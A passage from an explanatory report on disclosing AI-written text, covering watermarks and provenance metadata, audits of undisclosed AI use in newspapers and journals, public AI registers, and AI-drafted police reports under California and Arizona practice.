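*Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 5 October 2026) describes OpenAI's textGrain system. Like SynthID-Text, it steers the model's random choice of words, but it explicitly limits how much of that randomness the key may remove. In Li's example, a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold" might write "warm" 70% of the time under some keys and 30% under others. The average across keys stays at 50%, and the choice under any one key is still partly random, so repeated requests can give varied answers.

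That freedom can make a watermark harder to detect. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) work out when any test could find the mark in a long text after people have edited it. If the model's words stay fairly unpredictable, textGrain and two other schemes have the same limit. The number of surviving marked tokens must grow faster than the square root of the text's length, which agrees with the dilution formula. If the words become more predictable, textGrain becomes undetectable sooner than the other two. They also construct a small scheme with the same budget that remains detectable where textGrain doesn't, so the weakness comes from textGrain's particular design.

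OpenAI's own test results look much better than those for open SynthID-Text. On psychology, its detector caught about 80% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with a 1% false alarm rate (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. OpenAI also said that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID, but its documents gave no figures. The OpenAI and SynthID-Text tests used different models, subjects and detectors, so they don't show which mark would do better on a benefits summary. Extensive rewriting or translation by other means weakens all these marks and can remove them.

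### Signed metadata and edit logs

A provider can also attach a record of a file's origin to the file. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing software use it too. The software that creates a file adds a short note on its origin to the *metadata*, the information stored with the contents, and signs the note with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed contents.

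The signed note is easier to read than a watermark, and its result isn't a matter of probability. Anthropic offers a free tool for checking files that Claude made, and other software that supports the standard can also read the note. The note shows only that Claude made or processed the file. Anthropic gives images such as PNG and JPEG files as examples of the formats covered.

The note is easily lost because it is attached to the file. When the caseworker copies the summary from the software's window into the case system, she copies the text without the metadata. If the software writes straight into a box on a form, there may never have been a separate file to sign. Converting or resaving a document, or photographing the screen, can also strip the note. A watermark survives all of this because it is in the choice of words.

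A watermark and a provenance record can also conflict. A caseworker could completely rewrite a signed document in a program that leaves the old provenance record in place, or paste watermarked text into a new file that has no record. Nemecek and colleagues warn that nothing keeps the two kinds of evidence consistent once people edit the file. China's labelling rules require the hidden metadata label to include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. That number could in principle lead an investigator to a fuller record, if somebody kept one.

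An *edit log* is that fuller record. It stores what the software inserted, what the person changed and when. For Oakes's summary, an invented log might read:

- 10:42: software inserts 24 sentences.
- 10:44: caseworker corrects the year of an operation.
- 10:45: caseworker changes "admits that he still drives" to "still drives".
- 10:46: caseworker signs. Recording not opened.

The log's four lines are enough to establish which sentences the model wrote. They also show that the caseworker never returned to the interview, which no watermark could show. An appeal officer who saw the last line would have good reason to play the recording, though the log itself wouldn't reveal the missing wall.

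Logs also have gaps. If an official reads a model's reasons on his own phone and types them into the file, the log records him as their author. If a caseworker pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot, the log may show the paste without its source. A watermark could help with pasted text, because a long enough passage would carry the provider's mark. Using both logs and watermarks would close more gaps than using either alone.

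| Question about Oakes's summary | Watermark | Signed file metadata | Edit log with first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow text copied to another document? | Yes | Rarely | No, it stays in the office's system |
| Does it show which sentences the model wrote? | Only roughly, for long stretches | No | Yes |
| Does it show whether anyone checked the recording? | No | No | Yes, if the system records this |
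| Who controls it? | The model's provider | The firm that signs, and anyone who saves the file | The office |

The last row is the main objection to relying on logs. The office whose decision Oakes disputes would hold the evidence, and could keep it for only a month or switch logging off. Detailed logs also put staff under surveillance, since a record of every keystroke shows how fast a caseworker types and when she stops. An office could avoid most of this surveillance by keeping only the first draft, the signed version and a note of whether anyone opened the recording. Requiring it to keep the first draft, as California does for police reports, would remove the temptation to delete it.

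Providers could also keep logs, which would resolve the ambiguity that limits Chen's counts. But a software company would then hold the transcripts of medical and benefits interviews for as long as a dispute might arise. That seems hard to justify when the office already has the same information.

### Who can read a mark

A mark protects someone only if that person, or somebody acting for them, can detect it. A European Commission (2026) study on marking AI text judges techniques partly by how easily people can verify a mark and interpret the result correctly, and by whether one detector could work for every provider. As of December 2026, the main text marks do poorly on both criteria.

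| Provider | Which text carries a mark | Who can check text for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide | Approved bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, media, researchers, schools and EU civil society groups, plus some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, under a rollout announced in October; other developers' products only if they switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
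| Google | Gemini's app and website | Early testers and journalists |

The public checking tools cover media other than text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public checker for images and audio. The European Broadcasting Union says in a guide to detection tools that anyone can ask Gemini about an image or video, while Google's detector dashboard is for testers and journalists. The agency Opace (2026) compared the providers' pages on 30 October and found that Google's public checks did not accept text.

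Providers have some reason for caution. OpenAI cites the risks of missed watermarks and false positives. Li adds that unlimited access to a detector would help people remove a watermark, because they could test whether their attempts had worked. He suggests limiting who may use a detector and how often, and setting rules for interpreting the result.

Suppose Oakes wants to know whether a model wrote his summary. He first has to get the summary, perhaps by asking for a copy of his personal data, and find out which company's model the software uses. Each detector recognises only its own provider's mark, so a negative result from Anthropic wouldn't rule out OpenAI. He then needs someone with access to the right detector, and a European charity might qualify where he does not. If all this works, he learns that Claude was probably involved in a text of 24 sentences, which the office could have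 told him more precisely in one line.

So the watermark is little use to Oakes while the office is honest about its software. It becomes useful if the office denies using a model, or doesn't know that a caseworker has been pasting interviews into her own chatbot. A charity or regulator with a detector could then produce evidence without relying on the office. A missing watermark wouldn't prove that the text was written without a model, since the text might be too short or the model might not add watermarks.

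Nemecek and colleagues point to watermarking schemes with a public key, which let anyone verify a mark without being able to forge one. Other schemes can carry a short message in the text, such as the version of the model. The message could be a reference number for the office's log, so that a copied sentence could be traced to its record. It could also be an account number, which is what the users who feared surveillance were worried about. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outsider can confirm Anthropic's assurance that its mark doesn't identify people, because a company could give each customer a different key without visibly changing the text.

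Detectors may also flag letters from people like Oakes, who used a chatbot to express their own case. Suppose an office receives 10,000 appeal letters of about 400 tokens, 1,000 of them from a watermarked model, and uses a detector as good as the one in the SynthID-Text test. It would flag 57% of the watermarked letters, or 570, and 1% of the other 9,000, or 90. About one flagged letter in seven would come from someone who had not used the model, and many of the rest would come from people like Oakes.

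The office could set a stricter threshold to protect those 90, but it would then miss more of the marked letters, and the change wouldn't help Oakes, whose letter does carry the mark. The provider decides how to calibrate the detector and who may query it, so a person whose letter is flagged can dispute the result only with the provider's own tools. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to publish their error rates and want a way to challenge results without relying on the provider alone. Until that exists, an official who receives a flagged appeal should read what it says about the wall and play the recording.

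## Surveys and audits of how often AI use is disclosed

If writers honestly disclosed when they had used a model, detectors would matter much less. Readers say they want this disclosure and many publishers require it, so researchers can compare what writers do with both. Most of the figures come from newspapers and scientific journals, because outsiders can collect those texts but not benefits files.

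### What readers say they want

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 randomly selected American adults. According to MarketingProfs' *More Concerned Than Excited*, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made something, and 53% were not confident that they could. Search Engine Journal's *Pew* summarised this as 76% wanting labels, which goes further than the answers, since someone can want to know the difference and still doubt that labels would be honest.

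Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, cite another Pew survey in which 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew an AI had written it. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, uses surveys of about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. The Reuters Institute reports that respondents expected a larger role for AI to make news cheaper and faster but less transparent and less trustworthy. They were more comfortable with AI in background jobs such as editing and translation.

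An editor could reasonably conclude that readers want AI use to be labelled but will trust a publication less for labelling it, which is roughly what the experiments on trust found.

### American newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven.

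Few of these authors broke a published rule. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it. EU rules would have allowed many of the same articles to run without a label if an editor had reviewed them.

Researchers checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second, which makes it doubtful that anyone had properly reviewed the AI-generated articles. Small newspapers with few editors probably make more mistakes anyway, so AI may not account for the whole gap. But typical errors included invented quotations, and the people supposedly quoted had no label to suggest where the words came from.

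False positives can't explain much of the missing disclosure. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national papers published before ChatGPT existed, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would have been written by people, or two of the 200 the researchers read. The rate could be higher for local sports reports than for national opinion pieces. Pangram employees were among the researchers, though an outside test they cite found a similar rate of 0.08%.

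It is harder to know what the model did. Pangram classified 43% of the flagged articles as mixed, but its results don't show whether a reporter asked a model for a paragraph or pasted one from a press release. The researchers found one article, apparently written by a human, with a quotation that looked AI-written and had probably come from the source that way. A reporter who didn't know this could not have disclosed it.

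### Journals that require authors to declare AI use

Scientific journals are a better test, because most have a policy on AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025. About 70% had a policy, nearly always one that allowed AI use and required authors to declare it. He and Bu estimated actual use by calculating which mixture of human and AI text best fit the frequency of each adjective in a group of abstracts. Estimated AI use grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

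He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, declared that AI had helped with the writing. The share reached 0.43% in early 2025, when the estimated level of AI content was about 40 times that share. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported this as one in 40 suspected papers admitting AI use. However, He and Bu estimated AI content across whole groups of abstracts and did not identify individual papers that used AI without declaring it. They accept that their estimate may count formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI text.

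The 0.1% depends heavily on which papers were available to download, mostly open-access ones. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled 12,866 articles from engineering journals, including some behind subscriptions, and checked by reading every AI-use declaration its search found. None of the articles from before 2023 had one. The share with a declaration was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Among the 2025 articles it was 7.0% at Elsevier, 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration about generative AI, and Cokyasar concludes that the figures largely reflect which publishers ask for disclosure.

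In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale, who work at the American Association for Cancer Research, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on submissions to the association's ten journals. It flagged 23% of 11,959 abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of 18,467 abstracts from 2021 to September 2022, before ChatGPT. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the association required it.

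Other medical publishers rely on what authors tell them. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports 1,431 disclosures in 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%) sent to BMJ Group journals in 2024, after the publisher made disclosure compulsory. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports a lower rate at the JAMA Network, though it rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their result with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI. That comparison exaggerates non-disclosure, because the surveys cover all of a researcher's work and the disclosure covers one manuscript. In a *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, described by Library Learning Space (2025), relatively few had used AI to prepare a manuscript,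 but those who did often reported not disclosing it.

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) looked for disclosure statements in papers from two AI conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026.

| Texts | How authors could or had to disclose | Share that disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in many fields, since 2023 | According to each journal's policy, if it had one | 0.1% |
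| 82,829 submissions to JAMA Network journals | Compulsory question | 2.7% |
| Engineering articles published in 2025 | Varied, with a separate declaration at Elsevier | 3.7% |
| 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals | Compulsory disclosure on submission | 5.7% |
| 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP | In the text or on a checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR | In a separate section, which organisers encouraged | 64% |

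The rows differ in field and date as well as in the wording of the request. Computer scientists probably use AI tools more and feel less awkward about saying so, and the ICLR papers are among the most recent.

A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee useful statements, either. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosure statements mentioned editing the paper, and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's own survey considered the use most in need of disclosure. Few authors may have generated any, but 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. Such a widely copied statement tells readers little about how AI was used in any one paper.

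### When a false alarm looks like secrecy

An audit that uses a detector counts a human-written text as undisclosed AI use whenever the detector wrongly flags it, because the author had no AI use to disclose. In an invented sample of 10,000 texts, some use AI, all of those disclose it, and the detector catches 80% of them. Any text the audit counts as undisclosed AI use would then be a human-written text that the detector wrongly flagged.

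| Texts that use AI | False alarm rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flagged texts that seem to hide AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 400 | about 10 | 2% |
| 500 | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |

The newspaper and cancer-journal audits resemble the first row, because their detector rarely flagged older texts but flagged many recent ones. Results are less reliable where AI use is rare. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used another detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025. The detector flagged 195, of which six (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. Before ChatGPT's release, however, it had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, and most of those were probably false alarms.

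If the false alarm rate was 1% throughout, about 73 of the 195 flagged articles were human work, and the six disclosures came from the other 122, a disclosure rate of 5%. If it was 2.2%, they came from about 35 articles, a rate of 17%. The disclosure rate could be more than five times the published figure, but most authors who used AI would still not have disclosed it.

Missed AI texts distort this share less. Originality.AI flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI use. If it missed undisclosed AI use at the same rate, the share of users who disclose would stay at 3.1%, though more authors would have used AI without disclosing it.

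These corrections adjust average rates but can't show that a particular author was wrongly flagged. In the cancer journals, authors from English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have an abstract flagged. The others may use AI more, often to write in a second language, or the detector may wrongly flag their English more often.

### Why writers say nothing

Writers might not disclose AI use because they fear a penalty, don't know the rule, aren't sure whether a particular use counts, or are confident that nobody will check. He and Bu suggest that authors don't know the policies well and worry about their reputations, but did not measure either. The *Times Higher Education* headline made the worry about stigma sound better established than it is.

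A reporter whose newspaper has no public policy on AI may well fail to disclose its use because they don't know the rule. That can't be the main reason at the JAMA Network, where authors have to answer a question about AI before they can submit. But the person who fills in the form may not know whether their co-authors used AI. Manuscripts sent to BMJ Group journals, for example, had between eight and nine authors on average.

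Researchers may plausibly doubt whether they need to disclose, because the rules are vague. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to tidy a paragraph may do all of these at once. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey disagreed widely about which uses need a statement. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite another survey, of 777 researchers, in which people also said they had not disclosed because they judged their own use appropriate or saw AI as a normal tool.

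In experiments, human readers penalise authors who disclose AI use, but the penalty may depend on what the author discloses. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no evidence that AI systems reviewing papers penalise a statement that AI assisted the authors, but all of them penalised a statement that AI had done all the work. If human reviewers react similarly, authors have the most reason to hide the uses that readers would most want to know about. The many ICLR statements about polishing are consistent with this, but also with authors mostly using AI for polishing.

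In late 2023 the cancer journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Pangram flagged fewer reviews that quarter, but the number then began to rise again. The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) says that relying on authors' declarations "is insufficient", and it now demands an audit trail from authors whose position papers show significant AI involvement. This makes it riskier not to disclose AI use, but authors whom the detector wrongly flags also have to produce the evidence.

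The audits show that publishers who ask clearly tend to get more disclosures, but that asking is not enough. They can't distinguish people who answer "no" because they fear the editors' reaction from people who doubt that their use counts. A publisher could separate the two by randomly assigning different versions of the form. Hiding the answer from editors until they had decided would remove most of the fear, and replacing the general question with a list of specific uses would remove much of the doubt. A version warning that staff would check a sample of submissions would test the effect of enforcement.

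### Public registers of AI tools

Public bodies can also disclose the software they use in a register, rather than leaving disclosure to individual staff. Britain does this through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which each record describes one tool. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, ministers announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central government departments. Bodies may withhold information that could, for instance, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the process.

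The register grew slowly at first, then faster. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 36 records from the previous few months, ten of them from devolved administrations and local government. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later gave a total of 125 records and reported that the government had met its target for the end of 2025. That target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded their attached public bodies. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 bodies.

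None of these totals is a disclosure rate, because nobody outside government knows how many tools there are. Auditors can't run a detector on a department's internal files as they can on a newspaper. The closest they can get is to compare the register with tools that campaigners have found by other means. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* reports that many high-risk systems known to British civil society groups were still missing from it.

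Since February 2025, most Commonwealth agencies in Australia have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), on an audit by the research centre ADM+S, reports that many have not made theirs easy to find or informative. Such a statement could satisfy the rule and still go unnoticed, and so fail the second step that Oakes's notice had to pass.

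Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that British officials analysed the published records in March 2026 to see how well they increase public understanding and trust. Higher trust would be an odd measure of success for someone like Oakes, because he trusted the office's account of what he had said, and a good record would have given him a reason to check it.

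## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Among the documents that models now help write, American police reports come closest to testing the last two of the six steps, acting on a disclosure and getting a different result, because the suspect usually has a lawyer, the camera has usually kept a recording, and a judge can decline to rely on the officer's report. Of these three safeguards, Oakes had only the recording, which nobody played.

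### From the recording to the signature

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Truleo sells a competing product that works in roughly the same way.

1. The officer uploads the camera footage and software transcribes the audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, an officer can create a draft five minutes after the recording stops.
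2. The officer chooses a type of incident, such as a traffic violation, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative.
3. The officer fills in bracketed gaps that the software leaves for further details, and can change anything else.
4. The officer signs the report to vouch for its accuracy and sends it to the department's records system.

The model works only from the audio. If a trooper smells alcohol but doesn't say so aloud, the smell is not in the transcript, and the trooper has to add it afterwards. Officers are therefore encouraged to narrate events as they happen, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill that became California's law on these reports.

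The finished report affects a case long before any trial. Prosecutors rely on it when deciding whether to charge someone, judges may rely on it when deciding whether to hold the suspect before trial, and defence lawyers use it to advise on plea offers. If the case reaches trial, the officer will probably reread the report before testifying, and the defence will look for differences between the report and the testimony. But most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases nobody cross-examines the officer about the report.

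### What police departments gain

The main argument for the tools is that they save time. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes Michigan departments that are short of staff, and reports Axon's claim that Draft One halves report-writing time. In a demonstration for Fox News, a deputy in Pima County, Arizona, spent five minutes on a report that he said would normally take 30. Techdirt reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said the tool could free up 25% of an officer's time. The two Axon figures would be consistent only if officers spent half their working time on reports.

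The best evidence is a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, which found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports. It was the only such trial when the Assembly committee wrote its analysis in July 2025. The committee suspected that reviewing and editing the drafts used up the savings. This is plausible if officers check the drafts properly. The deputy's draft saved him 25 minutes, but if the stop lasted longer than that, playing it back at normal speed would take more time than he had saved.

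Less is known about the drafts' quality. Axon says studies of quality and bias have shown that Draft One produces high-quality narratives. Fair and Just Prosecution objects in *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) that without independent testing and published results, nobody outside the company can tell how often the drafts are accurate.

The tools might still improve on reports that officers write from memory at the end of a shift, which also contain mistakes. A draft based on the recording could preserve a suspect's exact words where the officer would have paraphrased them. To settle the question, independent reviewers would have to check both kinds of report against the recordings and count the errors in each.

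### The absent officer and the frog

In September 2024 Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that his office would not accept any narrative written with AI's help. His memo, obtained by GeekWire, described "an otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Clark thought an officer reviewing a lot of material on deadline could easily miss such an error. Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and embellishment, and that an officer had to edit, review and approve every report.

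The best-known mistake was in a report from Heber City, Utah, that described an officer turning into a frog. The camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The news spread in January 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post, cites local television as its source that Draft One wrote the narrative, and quotes a police sergeant who said this was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

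Someone in Heber City caught the frog error without needing the recording, because it could not be true. An extra officer at the scene is possible, so a reviewer would have to remember who was there, or check, to notice that error. The blog post gives a hypothetical error that is even harder to catch, in which a report says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he only reached towards it. The difference could help justify a search or a shooting, and either version reads like an ordinary police report.

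A model can also produce plausible errors by wrongly connecting separate facts. A healthcare worker told California legislators that software had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Reviewers often miss errors that fit the rest of a story. In Biro's simulation, for example, most of the doctors missed the error when a draft overlooked a blood clot.

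An Oklahoma City detective has defended the drafts by saying that everything in them "was heard". The dialogue about the frog was also heard, but it came from a television, and the model had no reliable way to tell. It could as easily mistake a bystander's accusation or a name on the police radio for part of the incident.

These cases don't show how common errors are, because they became public only after somebody noticed them. The frog case shows only that review can catch an obvious error. Clark complained that Axon did not track how many errors its drafts contained or how many of them officers corrected. Axon would have needed to keep the drafts to do so.

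### Why Axon did not keep the first draft

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records from police agencies. Techdirt reprinted it as *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025). EFF found that once an officer had copied the text into the police report and closed the window, Draft One kept neither the model's draft nor the officer's edited versions. Axon's audit log could show that an officer had used the tool, but no one could compare the model's words with the officer's.

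According to EFF, an Axon product manager said at a roundtable, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors have to give the defence certain evidence, and a stored draft would be one more document to find, review and perhaps hand over.

Axon's position has some merit. When an officer types a report by hand, nobody keeps the sentences he deletes, and a defendant has no general right to see them. But the officer wrote those sentences himself, and a lawyer can ask him about them when he testifies, whereas a lawyer can't question the software that produced a model's draft.

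Without the AI draft, it is harder to tell whether the officer or the model made an error in the report. EFF worries that an officer whose testimony contradicts his report could say "the AI wrote that", and nobody could prove otherwise. Clark worried that an honest officer who had overlooked the model's mistake would be unable to show that the model had made it. The defence could then accuse him of lying under oath, and prosecutors might have to disclose the episode to the defence whenever he testified again.

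The officer is unlikely to remember the missing information, since people in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues had trouble remembering after only a week, and a criminal trial may be a year away.

### What California and Utah require

California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and organisations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it. Utah had passed a narrower law, SB 180, earlier in 2025.

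| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI helped to write the report | Yes, naming the program | Yes |
| Officer vouches for the accuracy of the report | Yes | Yes |
| Department keeps the model's first draft | Yes, for as long as it keeps the report | No |
| Record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on | Yes | No |
| Limits on what the vendor may do with the data | Yes | No |

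California's notice must read, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The enacted text lets a department put the notice on every page or "within the body of the text", as long as it is prominent, so a single sentence in a ten-page report might comply. Summaries of the law usually mention only the notice on every page. KVPR (2025), a public radio station serving Fresno, described it that way, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) told staff the same.

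The phrase "either fully or in part" also doesn't distinguish a narrative that the model wrote entirely from one in which it tidied a paragraph of dictation. A lawyer needs the first draft to find out which it was.

The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required departments to keep every draft readily accessible. Under the final text, an officer who dislikes the first draft can generate a second and edit that one. The department must still keep the first, but comparing it with the signed report would not separate the officer's changes from the model's. An officer could use this to disguise edits, or cause the same confusion by accident.

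The audit trail only has to identify the person who used the tool and the footage the report is based on. It does not have to show whether the officer played any of that footage before signing.

Section 13663 also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which is fair to the officer, who never said what the model wrote. A lawyer therefore probably can't read out the draft at trial as the officer's earlier account and ask why the story has changed. The lawyer can still ask why the officer deleted a sentence, since the deletion was his own act. A more serious problem could arise before trial, when prosecutors in California generally have to hand over the statements of witnesses they plan to call. A prosecutor might argue that the draft falls outside that duty because it is nobody's statement. The section requires departments to keep the draft but doesn't give the defence a right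 to see it. The prosecution should still have to disclose a draft that would help the defendant, but a prosecutor who has never opened it won't know that it would.

The law covers fewer tools than its notice suggests. It applies to systems that draft narratives from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. It doesn't seem to cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the result into a report, though the risk of error is similar and the department has even less of a record. It is unclear whether the law covers narratives drafted from other recordings. Axon's guide allows officers to use Draft One on any playable file in its evidence system, so a covered product could draft a narrative from a witness's mobile phone video, which isn't a listed kind of recording. *SB 524*, a note by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder, stresses that the law doesn't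 reach every public agency or every use of AI.

Section 13663 sets no penalty and does not specify what a court should do when a report lacks the notice or a department has lost the draft. A defendant would have to persuade a judge that the breach mattered in his case.

### How departments responded

The law conflicted with Axon's design. When the governor signed it, EFF saw three ways for California departments to comply: Axon could change Draft One, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. Having officers save the drafts makes the safeguard depend on the same officers it is meant to check.

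Some departments complied by not using generative AI to write reports. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued that December, the San Diego Police Department told officers that it did not authorise any generative AI program for this purpose. But in July 2026 it asked vendors for information about such programs, according to McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026). The Los Angeles sheriff's department summarised the law for its staff two weeks before it took effect and expected to issue its own policy later.

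No published audit appears to count how many California departments keep first drafts, and no reported case appears to have depended on a first draft. Defence lawyers have begun to prepare. The public defenders' association has Axon's user guide on its website, which should help lawyers ask for the right records.

Elsewhere, police use of AI was growing faster than state rules by mid-2026, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026). Milwaukee's police have rules for generative AI but don't yet use it. Blake (2026) reports in *Will MPD use generative artificial intelligence?* that defence lawyers there are asking what it would mean for criminal cases. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments have adopted the tools, and the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has warned them to "be cautious", according to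 Jones (2026) in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

### A court that would not rely on the notice

The first prominent example of a notice of AI use changing the course of a case came from Arizona. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper stopped a driver in Phoenix and accused him of driving drunk at 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported the smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that it was "generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations.

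At the driver's first hearing, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court said the court could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written some or all of the allegations. He therefore could not determine *probable cause*, the reasonable grounds a court needs to hold a suspect, and he released the driver. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), he left open the possibility that the case could proceed. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that the driver then missed his court date on 12 November.

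The experiments on readers would not have predicted this. Most of their participants who saw a label trusted the writer less but did little about it. By contrast, the state had to persuade Fenzel, and he could decline. The official who reviewed Oakes's claim could confirm the signed refusal in front of him without being persuaded of anything.

Still, it is hard to say that the notice protected the driver from a bad report, because nobody had pointed to an error and the trooper's account may have been entirely correct. A driver with the same notice would have gone free whether innocent or guilty. The ruling also didn't depend on whether the trooper had checked the draft. The Arizona Department of Public Safety requires troopers to check drafts against camera footage and other evidence, and a supervisor to review the result. If the trooper did this, the notice didn't record it, and the commissioner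 had no way to find out.

A second case shows the limits of the ruling. On 12 November police in Gilbert, also in Maricopa County, arrested a woman after a family dispute, and the officer acknowledged using Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge because the report gave too little evidence that the alleged victim feared immediate injury. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, although he gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about the AI's contribution. The notice seems to have changed little in Gilbert, although Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the local report of this case, treats both rulings as resistance to AI-assisted reports. Both rulings came from one commissioner at an early stage, and other judges are free to disagree.

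The county's prosecutors responded by rewriting the notice. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reports on a 10 November email to police agencies, which her television station obtained. In it, the prosecutors' liaison officer admitted that prosecutors did not know exactly what judges expected. He offered draft wording stating that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation.

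That wording would be accurate and useful for an officer who wrote the report and had a model correct the grammar. It would be misleading for Draft One, because the model writes the narrative from a transcript and selects which parts of the recording to include. An officer who pasted the wording under such a report would be vouching for something untrue. The new notice would also give Fenzel a more reassuring description than the old one, but no more evidence.

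After these rulings, a department that is free to omit the notice has a reason to do so. California requires the notice for the tools its law covers. King County's ban gives officers who still want AI help an even stronger reason to hide it, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that a short narrative came from a model.

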